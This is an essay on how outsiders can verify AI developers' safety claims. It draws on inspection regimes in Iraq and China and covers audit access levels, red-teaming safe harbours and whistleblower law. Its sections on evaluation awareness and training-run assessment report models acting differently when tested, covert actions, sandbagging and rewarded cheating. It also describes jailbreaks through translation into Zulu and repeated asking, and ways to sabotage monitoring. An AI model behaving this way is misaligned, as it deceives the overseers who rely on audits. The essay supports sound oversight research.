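A state that joins the Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture agrees to let the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture visit its places of detention. The subcommittee needs no further consent. The state can object to a visit to a particular place only temporarily, and only on urgent and compelling grounds, such as a natural disaster or serious disorder there.

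Australia ratified the protocol in 2017. A delegation from the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture arrived on 16 October 2022 for a twelve-day visit, according to UTS's *UN torture prevention team halts an Australian visit. Why?* (2022), but suspended it after a week. The delegation had been unable to enter several places or get all the documents it wanted, according to the subcommittee's *UN Torture Prevention Body Suspends Visit To Australia Citing Lack Of Co-operation* (2022). The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Urgent action needed following termination of UN inspection* attributes the refusals to New South Wales and Queensland.

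The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture ended its visit to Australia in February 2023 after it did not receive all the assurances of unrestricted access it had requested. In *UN Torture Prevention Body Terminates Visit To Australia* (2023), its chair nevertheless praised the federal authorities' cooperation. The federal government had signed the protocol allowing such visits, but the states run the prisons and could refuse entry. An AI developer's contract with an evaluator could fail in the same way if a cloud provider or subsidiary held the records and had not agreed to share them.

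The ACT Human Rights Commission's *Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture terminates visit to Australia* notes that Australia's obligations continued after the visit ended. But Australia faced no fine, and the main consequence was embarrassment at becoming the second country, after Rwanda, to have a visit terminated. Embarrassment sometimes does lead a state to grant access. The subcommittee suspended a visit to Ukraine in May 2016 over access to security service premises and completed it that September. Standing consent without a penalty therefore has some value because it makes a refusal a recognisable breach, but it gives inspectors little help against an authority that doesn't mind the publicity.

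### Iraq and inspection by order

Iraq had much less choice. In April 1991, after a US-led coalition drove its army out of Kuwait, the Security Council adopted resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres and any nuclear weapons programme. Iraq formally accepted the terms, but under threat of continued sanctions and possibly renewed war. A new body, the UN Special Commission, would inspect the chemical, biological and missile sites that Iraq declared and any others the commission chose. The IAEA handled the nuclear inspections. That August, resolution 707 demanded unrestricted access to records and vehicles as well.

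Despite years of obstruction, the inspectors supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions and pursued discrepancies until Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had produced biological weapons agents. More documents emerged after Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected that August.

Access broke down over who could inspect and where. Iraq expelled the commission's American inspectors in November 1997 and tried to keep its presidential sites closed. In February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, negotiated access to eight of these sites on condition that diplomats accompanied the inspectors. In August Iraq stopped cooperating with new inspections, and on 31 October it ended all cooperation with the commission. It backed down in November under threat of air strikes, but a month later the commission's head reported that Iraq was still not cooperating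 fully. The inspectors left on 16 December, hours before American and British bombing began. Iraq then kept the commission and its successor out for almost four years.

Two things weakened the pressure on Iraq to comply. Resolution 687 tied the end of the oil embargo to disarmament, but in March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the argument that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. Iraq also accused the inspectors of spying. It had an interest in making that accusation, but American newspapers reported in early 1999 that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraq's leadership.

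In November 2002, the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1441, giving Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply and warning of "serious consequences". Inspectors returned later that month with the authority to go anywhere without notice, including the presidential sites, and to interview people in private, even outside Iraq. They could also freeze a site, stopping movement in and out so that nobody could remove evidence.

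By 7 March 2003 the inspectors had found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and a few empty chemical warheads. Iraq had begun to destroy the missiles. Blix, who now led the chemical, biological and missile inspections, reported no evidence of the underground or mobile weapons facilities that foreign intelligence services had described. But Iraq had not accounted for all its old chemical and biological weapons, and he thought the remaining work would take months. The IAEA had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The inspectors withdrew on 18 March, and the US-led invasion began two days later. A long American-led search after the war found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

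The inspectors' findings were therefore much closer to the truth than the claims used to justify the invasion. The threat of force had probably got the inspectors back into Iraq, but the governments making the threat did not wait for them to finish.

### American inspectors and Chinese audit firms

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities prevented it from fully inspecting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing national sovereignty and state secrets. Investors could buy shares in Chinese companies without knowing whether anyone had properly checked the auditors' work.

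The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law on 18 December 2020, required American regulators to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally determined that it lacked the necessary access in mainland China and Hong Kong. Roughly 200 Chinese companies were at risk of losing their American listings.

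On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with the Chinese authorities. The board could choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the authorities, see complete audit papers and interview staff. Some sensitive personal data was view-only, a form of managed access. From September to November the board's staff inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. On 15 December the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time and withdrew its determinations from the previous year. Later that month Congress shortened the deadline for future refusals to two years.

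The PCAOB's access was evidently more than a formality. In reports published in May 2023, it identified serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had examined.

### What an AI developer's terms could borrow

The right notice period depends on how quickly someone could hide the evidence. A developer can delete a log or shut down an undeclared model in minutes, so two hours' notice, which is short for a nuclear site, would be long for a data centre. Surprise visits alone would not solve this. The IAEA's seals and inspectors' power to freeze a site in Iraq suggest a better approach, in which the developer must preserve its logs in a form it can't alter undetected. For AAL-4, the highest of their assurance levels, Brundage and colleagues also envisage continuous checks that a deceptive company could not easily defeat. Notice matters less for evidence that changes slowly, such as the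 layout of a company's network or what hundreds of employees remember.

Managed access would suit many AI checks. A developer could keep unrelated source code hidden while an evaluator chose training runs at random and examined their records. If the developer withheld something, it would have to provide another way to answer the evaluator's question. But the chemical inspectors have lists of substances to test for, and nobody has a comparable list of signs that training rewarded deception. An evaluator looking for such signs would need to read widely in the records, and might miss relevant material if the developer could decide in advance what was unrelated.

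The size of a penalty for refusing inspection seems to matter less than whether the penalty is predictable and ends once inspectors gain access. China knew what the penalty would be and when it would apply, and the PCAOB lifted the threat within four months of the agreement. Iraq faced far heavier penalties but had reason to doubt that cooperation would end them. The European Union can fine AI developers for refusing, while a voluntary contract usually relies on the developer's wish to protect its reputation.

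The American law also penalized the listed companies, although the Chinese authorities were the ones blocking the inspectors. This was hard on companies that had no power to open the files themselves, but it gave China a strong economic reason to make a deal. If a cloud provider withholds records about a model, a government could similarly suspend the developer's right to sell the model until the evaluators have seen the records.

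## How much each depth of access can show

How much an auditor can conclude about an AI company depends on how thoroughly the auditor can examine it. One auditor might query a chatbot for a week, while another might study its training records for a year. If both reported finding no problems, the second report would deserve far more trust. Brundage and colleagues proposed their AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 to make this difference clear to people who rely on audits.

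### Four levels of assurance

Access is cumulative, so an auditor at one level also has everything listed for the levels below it.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years for the lead auditor | Continuous |
| Access to models | Black-box queries to several versions, with reasoning text and the option to turn off safety filters | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of training and test logs, records of computing power | White-box access to all models, training data, detailed logs | Tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure |
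| Access to the company | Written statements, an organisation chart, key staff | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Any system, process or decision, and internal messages about safety | Short-notice inspections of buildings and interviews with staff |
| Main methods | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities | Repeating some of the company's tests, checking that the audited model is the deployed one | Continuous monitoring, study of the models' inner workings | Several independent audit teams, hardware checks, attacks on the verification tools themselves |
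| Can detect | Dangers that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in documents | Negligence, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |
| Can miss | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion between several parties, compromised hardware | Entirely new evasion techniques, unknown flaws in cryptography |
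| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | Achievable now | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are rough estimates, and the later dates were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. AAL-2 also depended on better protection for trade secrets and on agreed methods, so although mid-2026 has passed, that does not mean anyone has completed such an audit.

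Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, meaning models at or near the limit of current capability, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, but concede that some professions would not count it as an audit. The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. Up to AAL-2, auditors can catch mistakes but must assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. From AAL-3, they also look for deception, and someone other than the company has to pay them. AAL-4 would probably need government involvement.

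### One claim at all four levels

Suppose a developer says, "The deployed model passed our biological-risk tests, and no stronger version is in internal use." The claim about internal use is subject to the completeness problem. Brundage and colleagues also warn of "portfolio blindness", where an audit examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one elsewhere. A developer may have research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product.

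At AAL-1, the auditor can put their own biology questions to several versions of the model with the safety filters off, and can read its reasoning. If the model gives usable help with a weapon, the auditor has good reason to doubt the developer's tests. If it doesn't, the auditor has learned only that a few weeks of fairly standard questions did not produce that help. For evidence about internal use, the auditor has an organisation chart, a few interviews and a written statement. A careless developer could supply a slightly different version from the one it deploys, or sign the statement without knowing what a research team is running. A deceptive developer could leave the stronger model off the list.

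An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the developer's biological tests, which makes it harder for the company to hide unfavourable results. The auditor also develops a statistical signature of the model to confirm that the audited and deployed versions match. Records of computing power and interviews in several departments may reveal an internal model that management forgot to mention. But the auditor examines samples and assumes they are typical, so carelessness in a team outside the sample could go unnoticed. A deceptive developer could also hide a stronger model by recording its computing power under another project.

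At AAL-3, the auditor can train the deployed model further on biology to see whether hidden abilities appear, and can follow major training runs as they happen. The auditor might then conclude that the company had no undisclosed runs above an agreed size. That size matters because some extra training, better tools or the removal of safeguards might be enough to produce a stronger version without a large run. A careless developer might not log that version as a new model. A deceptive developer would have to sabotage the monitoring or persuade another party, such as a cloud provider, to help hide the computing power.

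AAL-4 adds hardware attestation, in which processors supply signed proof of which software they are running. Independently chosen audit teams make unannounced visits, and employees can earn a bounty for reporting computing power missing from the accounts. These measures would very likely expose ordinary carelessness. To deceive the auditors, a developer would need an evasion technique the system's designers had not thought of or a previously unknown flaw in the cryptography.

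Even an AAL-4 auditor could verify the claim without establishing that the model is safe, because the developer's biological tests might be too easy. The word "stronger" also needs a definition, since one model can be better at biology and worse at programming. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria, which would help with both problems. They also want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. A developer can relax a filter or connect a new tool the day after the audit, which may make the same model more dangerous.

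### What black-box tests miss

In 2024, Casper and colleagues made the main technical argument against relying on black-box access. Testers can prove a failure exists by finding an input that causes it, but they cannot prove with a limited number of queries that no such input exists. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

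White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. An evaluator can calculate the gradient, which measures how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use a program to follow it towards an input that makes the model fail. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a person would be unlikely to think of them. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this method. Researchers developed them on an open model whose weights they had, then found that the attacks also worked on these two closed models.

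Evaluators with deeper access can also train the model further. Researchers have almost entirely undone a model's safety training by training it on a small number of harmful examples, which shows that a model can still have knowledge it refuses to share. A model that refuses every question about dangerous pathogens may therefore still be dangerous if someone steals it or the developer lets a customer retrain it.

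Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users, to illustrate the value of studying a model's inner workings. A black-box tester who suspects that a model panders to users' politics can only collect examples of it doing so or not doing so. A tester with white-box access can also check whether the model's internal state differs between users who say they are conservative and those who say they are liberal. Finding no difference would be stronger evidence than such examples that the model will not pander in this way. Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse a whole large model thoroughly.

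Evaluators can also find problems in the developer's records. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Reports of the developer's own tests also help evaluators concentrate on what the developer has not tried.

The argument is convincing in principle, but most of the evidence comes from open models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full white-box access on a closed model, so any estimate of how much more it would reveal there is still partly a guess.

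### Access levels and testing time

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, which describe what an evaluator receives. The assurance levels are separate and describe how far others can rely on the conclusion.

- **AL1** is black-box access before release, including saved checkpoints, the model's reasoning text and a version without the training that teaches it to refuse. The evaluator gets basic information about the training data and safeguards. This might suit a minor update.
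- **AL2** adds the ability to train the model on the evaluator's own data and to see the probabilities it gives to possible next words. The developer also explains in detail how it ran its own tests. This might suit a large jump in capability.
- **AL3** is white-box access, with a detailed breakdown of the training data and full reports of internal tests. It might suit a model whose release depends on the results.

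They consider AL2 clearly within reach. Developers had already offered various parts of it, though apparently none had gone beyond the basic information on training data. Evaluators still have to take the company's word for some of what they receive. OpenAI once formally confirmed to METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was better than no confirmation, but METR could not verify it without seeing those results.

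AL1 and AL2 allow at least 20 business days for testing, which the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations, and AL3 allows more. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had only one week. Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually cannot design new tests or rerun ones that failed. Over a longer period, though, the developer may keep changing the model while the evaluators work on an old version.

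More of one kind of access only partly makes up for a lack of another. Word probabilities can save time by letting an evaluator get a statistically sound result from fewer trials. But a company that hands over thousands of pages and allows a week to read them has given the evaluator very little. Some hidden behaviours are very hard to find from a model's answers, even when the evaluator has the complete training data.

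### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use and to behave differently as a result. It weakens black-box evidence because a model that behaves well in a test may be safe, or may be behaving well only because it has recognised the test. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately designed cars to behave differently in emissions tests, but an AI developer can be honest and still get misleading results.

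Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage leads, describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning text of OpenAI's o3 model and watched what it did next. When they removed remarks about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. An ordinary black-box tester cannot run this experiment, because it requires changing the model's reasoning partway through.

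Reading the reasoning text helps only if the model mentions its suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic examined the internal states of its model Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken test awareness 6.5 per cent of the time, while the model put such awareness into words only 0.8 per cent of the time. Another method, which translates internal states into text, found signs of unspoken awareness 16 per cent of the time. The 6.5 and 16 per cent figures are imprecise because the methods are new, but both suggest that a reader of the reasoning text would miss many cases. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to test awareness in two of its models, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

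Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects black-box results. This is a reasonable precaution, although the figures establish a substantial effect only in particular models and tests. If a model misbehaves in a test, the auditor has still found real misbehaviour, so evaluation awareness mainly casts doubt on reports that found none. In a biological test, the corresponding worry is sandbagging, where the model hides an ability that further training may bring out.

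Apollo Research asks for access to a model's reasoning text, internal states and versions with fewer safeguards, and for the ability to train the model further. It also proposes that outside evaluators have the same kinds of access as the company's own testers, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it or that an alternative works as well. This rule has the advantage of adapting as testing methods change. If Anthropic's own staff had to suppress a model's awareness of being tested before they could trust a result, an outsider probably has to as well.

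### Examining the training run

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that evaluators who test only the final checkpoint may be too late to detect scheming. A scheming model can escape detection if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to predict its behavior in other situations. The same tendency might have been easier to see earlier in training. Apollo Research is very uncertain about this but considers it likely. It proposes three tiers of outside assessment.

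In the first tier, the evaluator tests checkpoints for signs of problems such as seeking power or behaving well only to get through training. The developer can run a fixed set of tests and return the answers, or give the evaluator direct access. Direct access is more useful because the evaluator can follow up on anything odd.

Data inspections, the second tier, cover the example answers the model learned from, the tasks it practised on, the scoring rules and its recorded attempts. Checkpoint tests can reveal that a model schemes in an evaluator's exercise, but only the training records can show whether it also schemed during training and was rewarded for it. They may also show whether the cause was one faulty dataset, which the developer can fix fairly easily, or a general pressure across hundreds of tasks.

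The third tier is a process review, in which the developer shares a log of problems that arose during training and how it responded. A developer that sees alarming reasoning from the model might add examples of nicer-looking reasoning and continue training. Each repair may be sensible, but after enough of them the model may have learned to produce reassuring text rather than to behave better. Apollo Research thinks companies could share these logs more easily than training data, but nobody knows how many repairs are too many, which is the harder problem.

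Some early evidence supports testing earlier checkpoints. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, an online digest, Apollo Research tested checkpoints from an o3 training run that included no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint put what it expected the scoring program to reward ahead of what the developer wanted in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent for an earlier one. A tendency can therefore grow a great deal during training. But the case for these assessments depends mainly on tendencies that become visible and then disappear before release, which this result does not show.

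The Hugging Face break-in gives a more practical reason to look at training. MINT Research reports that OpenAI found complex cheating becoming more frequent in a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training later reinforced this behaviour. The outsiders who investigated the break-in had agreed to terms that excluded how the behaviour arose in training. Anthropic does some monitoring of its own training, but has acknowledged that it did not catch every faulty training task in time.

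### The case against deeper access

The most serious objection is that secrets could leak. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is a Google-supported study for the British defence institute RUSI, based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It lists risks such as theft of the model, stolen passwords, and accounts that stay open after an evaluation ends. One of its examples is LLaMA, which Meta distributed to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

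The leak of LLaMA's weights is a good argument against giving evaluators a copy of the weights, but deeper access does not require that. Casper and colleagues describe a method in which auditors develop tests on a mock model and dataset, and the developer then runs them on the real ones. Secure enclaves, sealed-off areas of a processor, may allow tests in which neither side sees the other's secrets. Black-box access also carries risks. OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large-scale automated queries to copy the abilities of OpenAI's models, which would have required no special access. Hurel and colleagues conclude that protection should match the particular risk, and they oppose a blanket restriction.

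How well such protection works depends on the kind of secret. Apollo Research points out that training data is mostly valuable in bulk, so a developer can protect it by limiting how much leaves its machines. An important algorithm may fit in a few sentences, and technical controls can't stop an evaluator from remembering it, so developers have to rely on confidentiality agreements. They already take a similar risk with their own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit, and Casper and colleagues think employees may be the greater risk.

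Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues hope automation will reduce costs, but accept that auditors may need to spend more as the consequences of missing a problem grow.

Delay matters more to a company trying to release a model before its rivals, because tests of the final version can hold up the release. Apollo Research replies that outsiders can assess a training run while it is under way. That would help, but the finished model would still need testing because it may differ from the checkpoints tested during training.

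The shortage of qualified evaluators is harder to solve. Brundage and colleagues suggest accreditation, and teams that combine specialists from several organisations. Even full access to training runs would not be enough to test for scheming, because there is no established method. Evaluators need access to develop the methods, but developers are reluctant to give it before the methods exist. Apollo Research hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its suggestions for starting small are sensible. A developer could share only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently, or give access to an old training run whose secrets have lost much of their commercial value.

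## Testing without the developer's agreement

An outsider who has no agreement with an AI developer can still buy an account, download any model whose weights are public, listen to employees who come forward, and study satellite or aerial images of data centres. This is often enough to disprove a safety claim, but confirming one is much harder. Unless an insider talks, an outsider can learn almost nothing about how a company trained a closed model or what it runs internally.

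### What a paying customer can prove

Public testing has found serious flaws. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, list dozens of examples, including ways to strip out a model's safeguards through the retraining services that developers sell to customers. Money is rarely the main obstacle. At list prices, one attempt by Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at a long simulated attack on a company network costs about $85, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

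A tester can refute the claim that a model never explains how to make a nerve agent with a single reproducible example, though even a thousand refusals would not confirm the claim. A developer can dismiss a lone screenshot as a fluke or a fake, so a careful tester makes the failure reproducible by recording the exact prompt, settings, date and model version.

Developers more often claim that failures are rare, which a tester checks by counting them. Suppose a developer claims a failure rate of at most 0.1 per cent. If the claim is true, a tester should expect at most about three failures in 3,000 trials, and the chance of seeing ten or more is at most about one in 900. Ten failures would therefore be strong evidence against the claim.

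A clean result supports much less. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate consistent with a clean run at 95 per cent confidence, which is about 3/n for large n. After 3,000 clean trials, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a product that handled a million such requests a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the tester would need about three million clean trials.

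Even this limit applies only to the version tested and the kinds of input sampled. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got past GPT-4's safeguards 79 per cent of the time by translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu, compared with less than 1 per cent in English. A test in English alone could have missed this weakness entirely. The trials may also not be independent, as when testers use three thousand rewordings of the same thirty questions. Nor do attackers sample at random. Someone who finds a prompt that works once in a thousand tries can send it a thousand times, with a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

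The same logic applies to claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) That one success proved that the model could carry out the attack, at least on a network with no active defenders. If it had failed all ten times, its true success rate could still have been as high as 26 per cent.

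### Models that anyone can download

Outsiders can learn far more about an open-weight model, because they can run it on their own computers and the developer cannot watch or interrupt the tests. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese model's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It did not use Z.ai's service, and nothing in the published method required Z.ai's help. CAISI had also run DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, on cloud hardware that spring.

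CAISI's test of DeepSeek's V4 Pro is a good example of verification without consent, because DeepSeek had made a claim that CAISI could check. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI could reproduce DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, where V4 Pro got 90 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 got 91. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro got 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 got 60. DeepSeek's published scores may well have been accurate, but the tests it chose made V4 Pro look closer to its rivals than it was.

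Z.ai had described GLM-5.2 as the strongest open model on standard coding tests, with ability roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI thought it probably was the strongest open model on those tests. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored well below Opus 4.6, an older model than Opus 4.7 or 4.8.

CAISI is not a neutral judge of Chinese models. It has since become CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists ensuring American dominance of international standards among the center's tasks. Outsiders can't rerun private tests to check for bias, but CAISI chose its tests for DeepSeek before it saw the results, and anyone who doubts its conclusions can download the same weights and run other tests. UK AISI used its own cyber tasks on GLM-5.2 and also found it about level with Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier.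 On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind.

The evaluations also covered matters on which Z.ai had published no results. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 plainly malicious cyber requests that CAISI sent it. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build working exploits without saying that the purpose was malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, but UK AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

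The danger could be greater than these refusal rates suggest, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. CAISI did not test a version with the refusals removed, so it did not measure what a determined criminal could do. UK AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not try to get their best performance.

The weights do not show what data Z.ai or DeepSeek used, which behaviour their training rewarded, or whether either company uses a stronger model internally. Z.ai's own service may also add filters that the downloaded model lacks, and CAISI warns that tests of that service could give different results, especially on safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI could run only a few cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of the way the model was hosted. They first published their results on 23 July 2026, four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing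 the weights, and did not say who hosted the model or whether Moonshot had helped.

CAISI relied on more than public access to test the American models in the comparison. It measured the abilities of GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models with their outer safety filters switched off, which an ordinary customer cannot do. A private group that repeated the comparison would have to compare the Chinese models' full abilities with the results of American models that refuse some of the tasks.

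### Account bans and hacking law

Anyone can buy access to a closed model, but the terms of service may forbid the most useful tests. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the research that had exposed flaws in their models. Enforcement was often lax, but they knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection had suspended accounts during public-interest research.

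Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the most accounts. It repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist who was investigating whether its model copied film images. The company gave him no warning or explanation, and he lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. It may also block a suspended researcher's credit card and email address, making it harder to open a new account.

A ban can also stop a researcher's other work on the same model, so some researchers avoid risking one. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers have chosen milder attacks over more dangerous ones and shared findings only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among people who do this work, so it leaves out anyone who gave up. If this caution is common, a lack of published failures is even weaker evidence of safety than the arithmetic suggests, because testers may have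 found failures and not published them.

Legal action is a less likely danger. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a company to sue someone who accesses its computers without authorisation or goes beyond the access they have. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but left open whether written terms alone can put part of a system off limits. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, and a jailbreak might count as bypassing one. Longpre and colleagues give examples of companies threatening or suing security researchers, but none of an AI developer suing someone for a safety test. The closest case they cite is OpenAI's allegation, in its defence against the *New York Times*, that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

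Official protection for this testing has gaps. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and a test for deception or bias may not count as security research. As *FLARE-AI* (2026) notes, exemptions from section 1201 of US copyright law also give only limited protection. The US Copyright Office rejected a proposed exemption for research on generative AI in October 2024, largely because it thought the problem came from account bans and company terms, which an exemption would not remove.

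### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two voluntary promises. In a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its rules for reporting flaws. Those rules usually require researchers to respect users' privacy and to keep a dangerous flaw confidential for a fixed period, typically 90 days. In a technical safe harbour, the developer also promises not to suspend researchers' accounts, or at least to offer a fair appeal and restore any account it suspended by mistake. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter supporting the proposal, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

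Criminals could claim to be researchers, but the legal promise would not protect someone who used a jailbreak to commit a crime, because it depends on what people did and not on who they are. The technical promise is harder to keep, since a developer must decide whether to block an account before it knows what the user intends. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and nonprofits vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. They also insist that the developer not be the sole judge of good faith, since it could then withdraw the protection from its critics.

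Developers have adopted the proposal unevenly. After reading a draft, OpenAI extended its legal protection to "academic model safety research", although the scope was unclear. Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed adversarial testing but made no explicit legal promise, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

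In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, launched its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that any organisation can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). The organisation waives conflicting terms of service and agrees not to sue researchers, even if they bypassed technical protections. The statement covers most of the legal safe harbour but contains no appeal process for suspended accounts. In its guidance, HackerOne cites General Motors and the UK Ministry of Defence as organisations that protect security researchers, but it cites no leading AI developer.

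Anthropic runs its bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws, through HackerOne. The May 2026 version of the programme excluded jailbreaks and gave Anthropic "final and sole discretion" over who had acted in good faith. The entry for HackerOne's AI safe harbour was blank. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* also does not cover adversarial testing of models. However, the company invites people to email it about jailbreaks and runs private bounties for flaws in its models.

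OpenAI has gone further, but with conditions. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty that pays for safety flaws such as hidden text that hijacks an AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. The bounty excludes jailbreaks. Anyone who wants to look for biological jailbreaks must apply to a separate programme and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement. This may well help OpenAI fix flaws, but it does little for verification, because the public learns about a failure only if OpenAI agrees.

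Even a perfect safe harbour would only protect black-box testing of products already on sale.

### What only insiders can reveal

Employees may know that managers skipped a test to meet a launch date, left bad results out of a report, or let a team use an unreleased model without supervision. A customer would see none of this. Insiders are also usually the only source on what a company knew when it made a claim. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave journalists and regulators thousands of internal documents, some of which showed that the company's own researchers had linked Instagram to harm among teenage girls. The documents were more useful than her word alone would have been, because others could examine them.

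California and the European Union now protect some people who report problems at AI developers.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Who has protection | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former staff, contractors, job applicants and others who learned of a breach through work |
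| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | A breach of the AI Act or of other EU law that the directive covers |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act | The company or a public authority, and in some cases the public |

The main weakness of California's Act is that its whistleblower protections cover only employees with safety duties. Another engineer who comes across a hidden model may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of law. The Act also counts a risk as "catastrophic" only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. But it forbids materially false statements about such risks, so a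 safety employee who reports a false statement is protected even if no disaster is near. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The European rules protect many more people and allow them to go public if, for example, the authorities fail to act within three months, or six in some cases. If a company punishes someone who made a report, it must prove that it had another reason. But the rules cover breaches of EU law, so they may not protect someone who reports a broken voluntary safety promise. They probably also give little protection to an employee in San Francisco, who could send information to the European Commission but would struggle to enforce European employment rights against an American employer.

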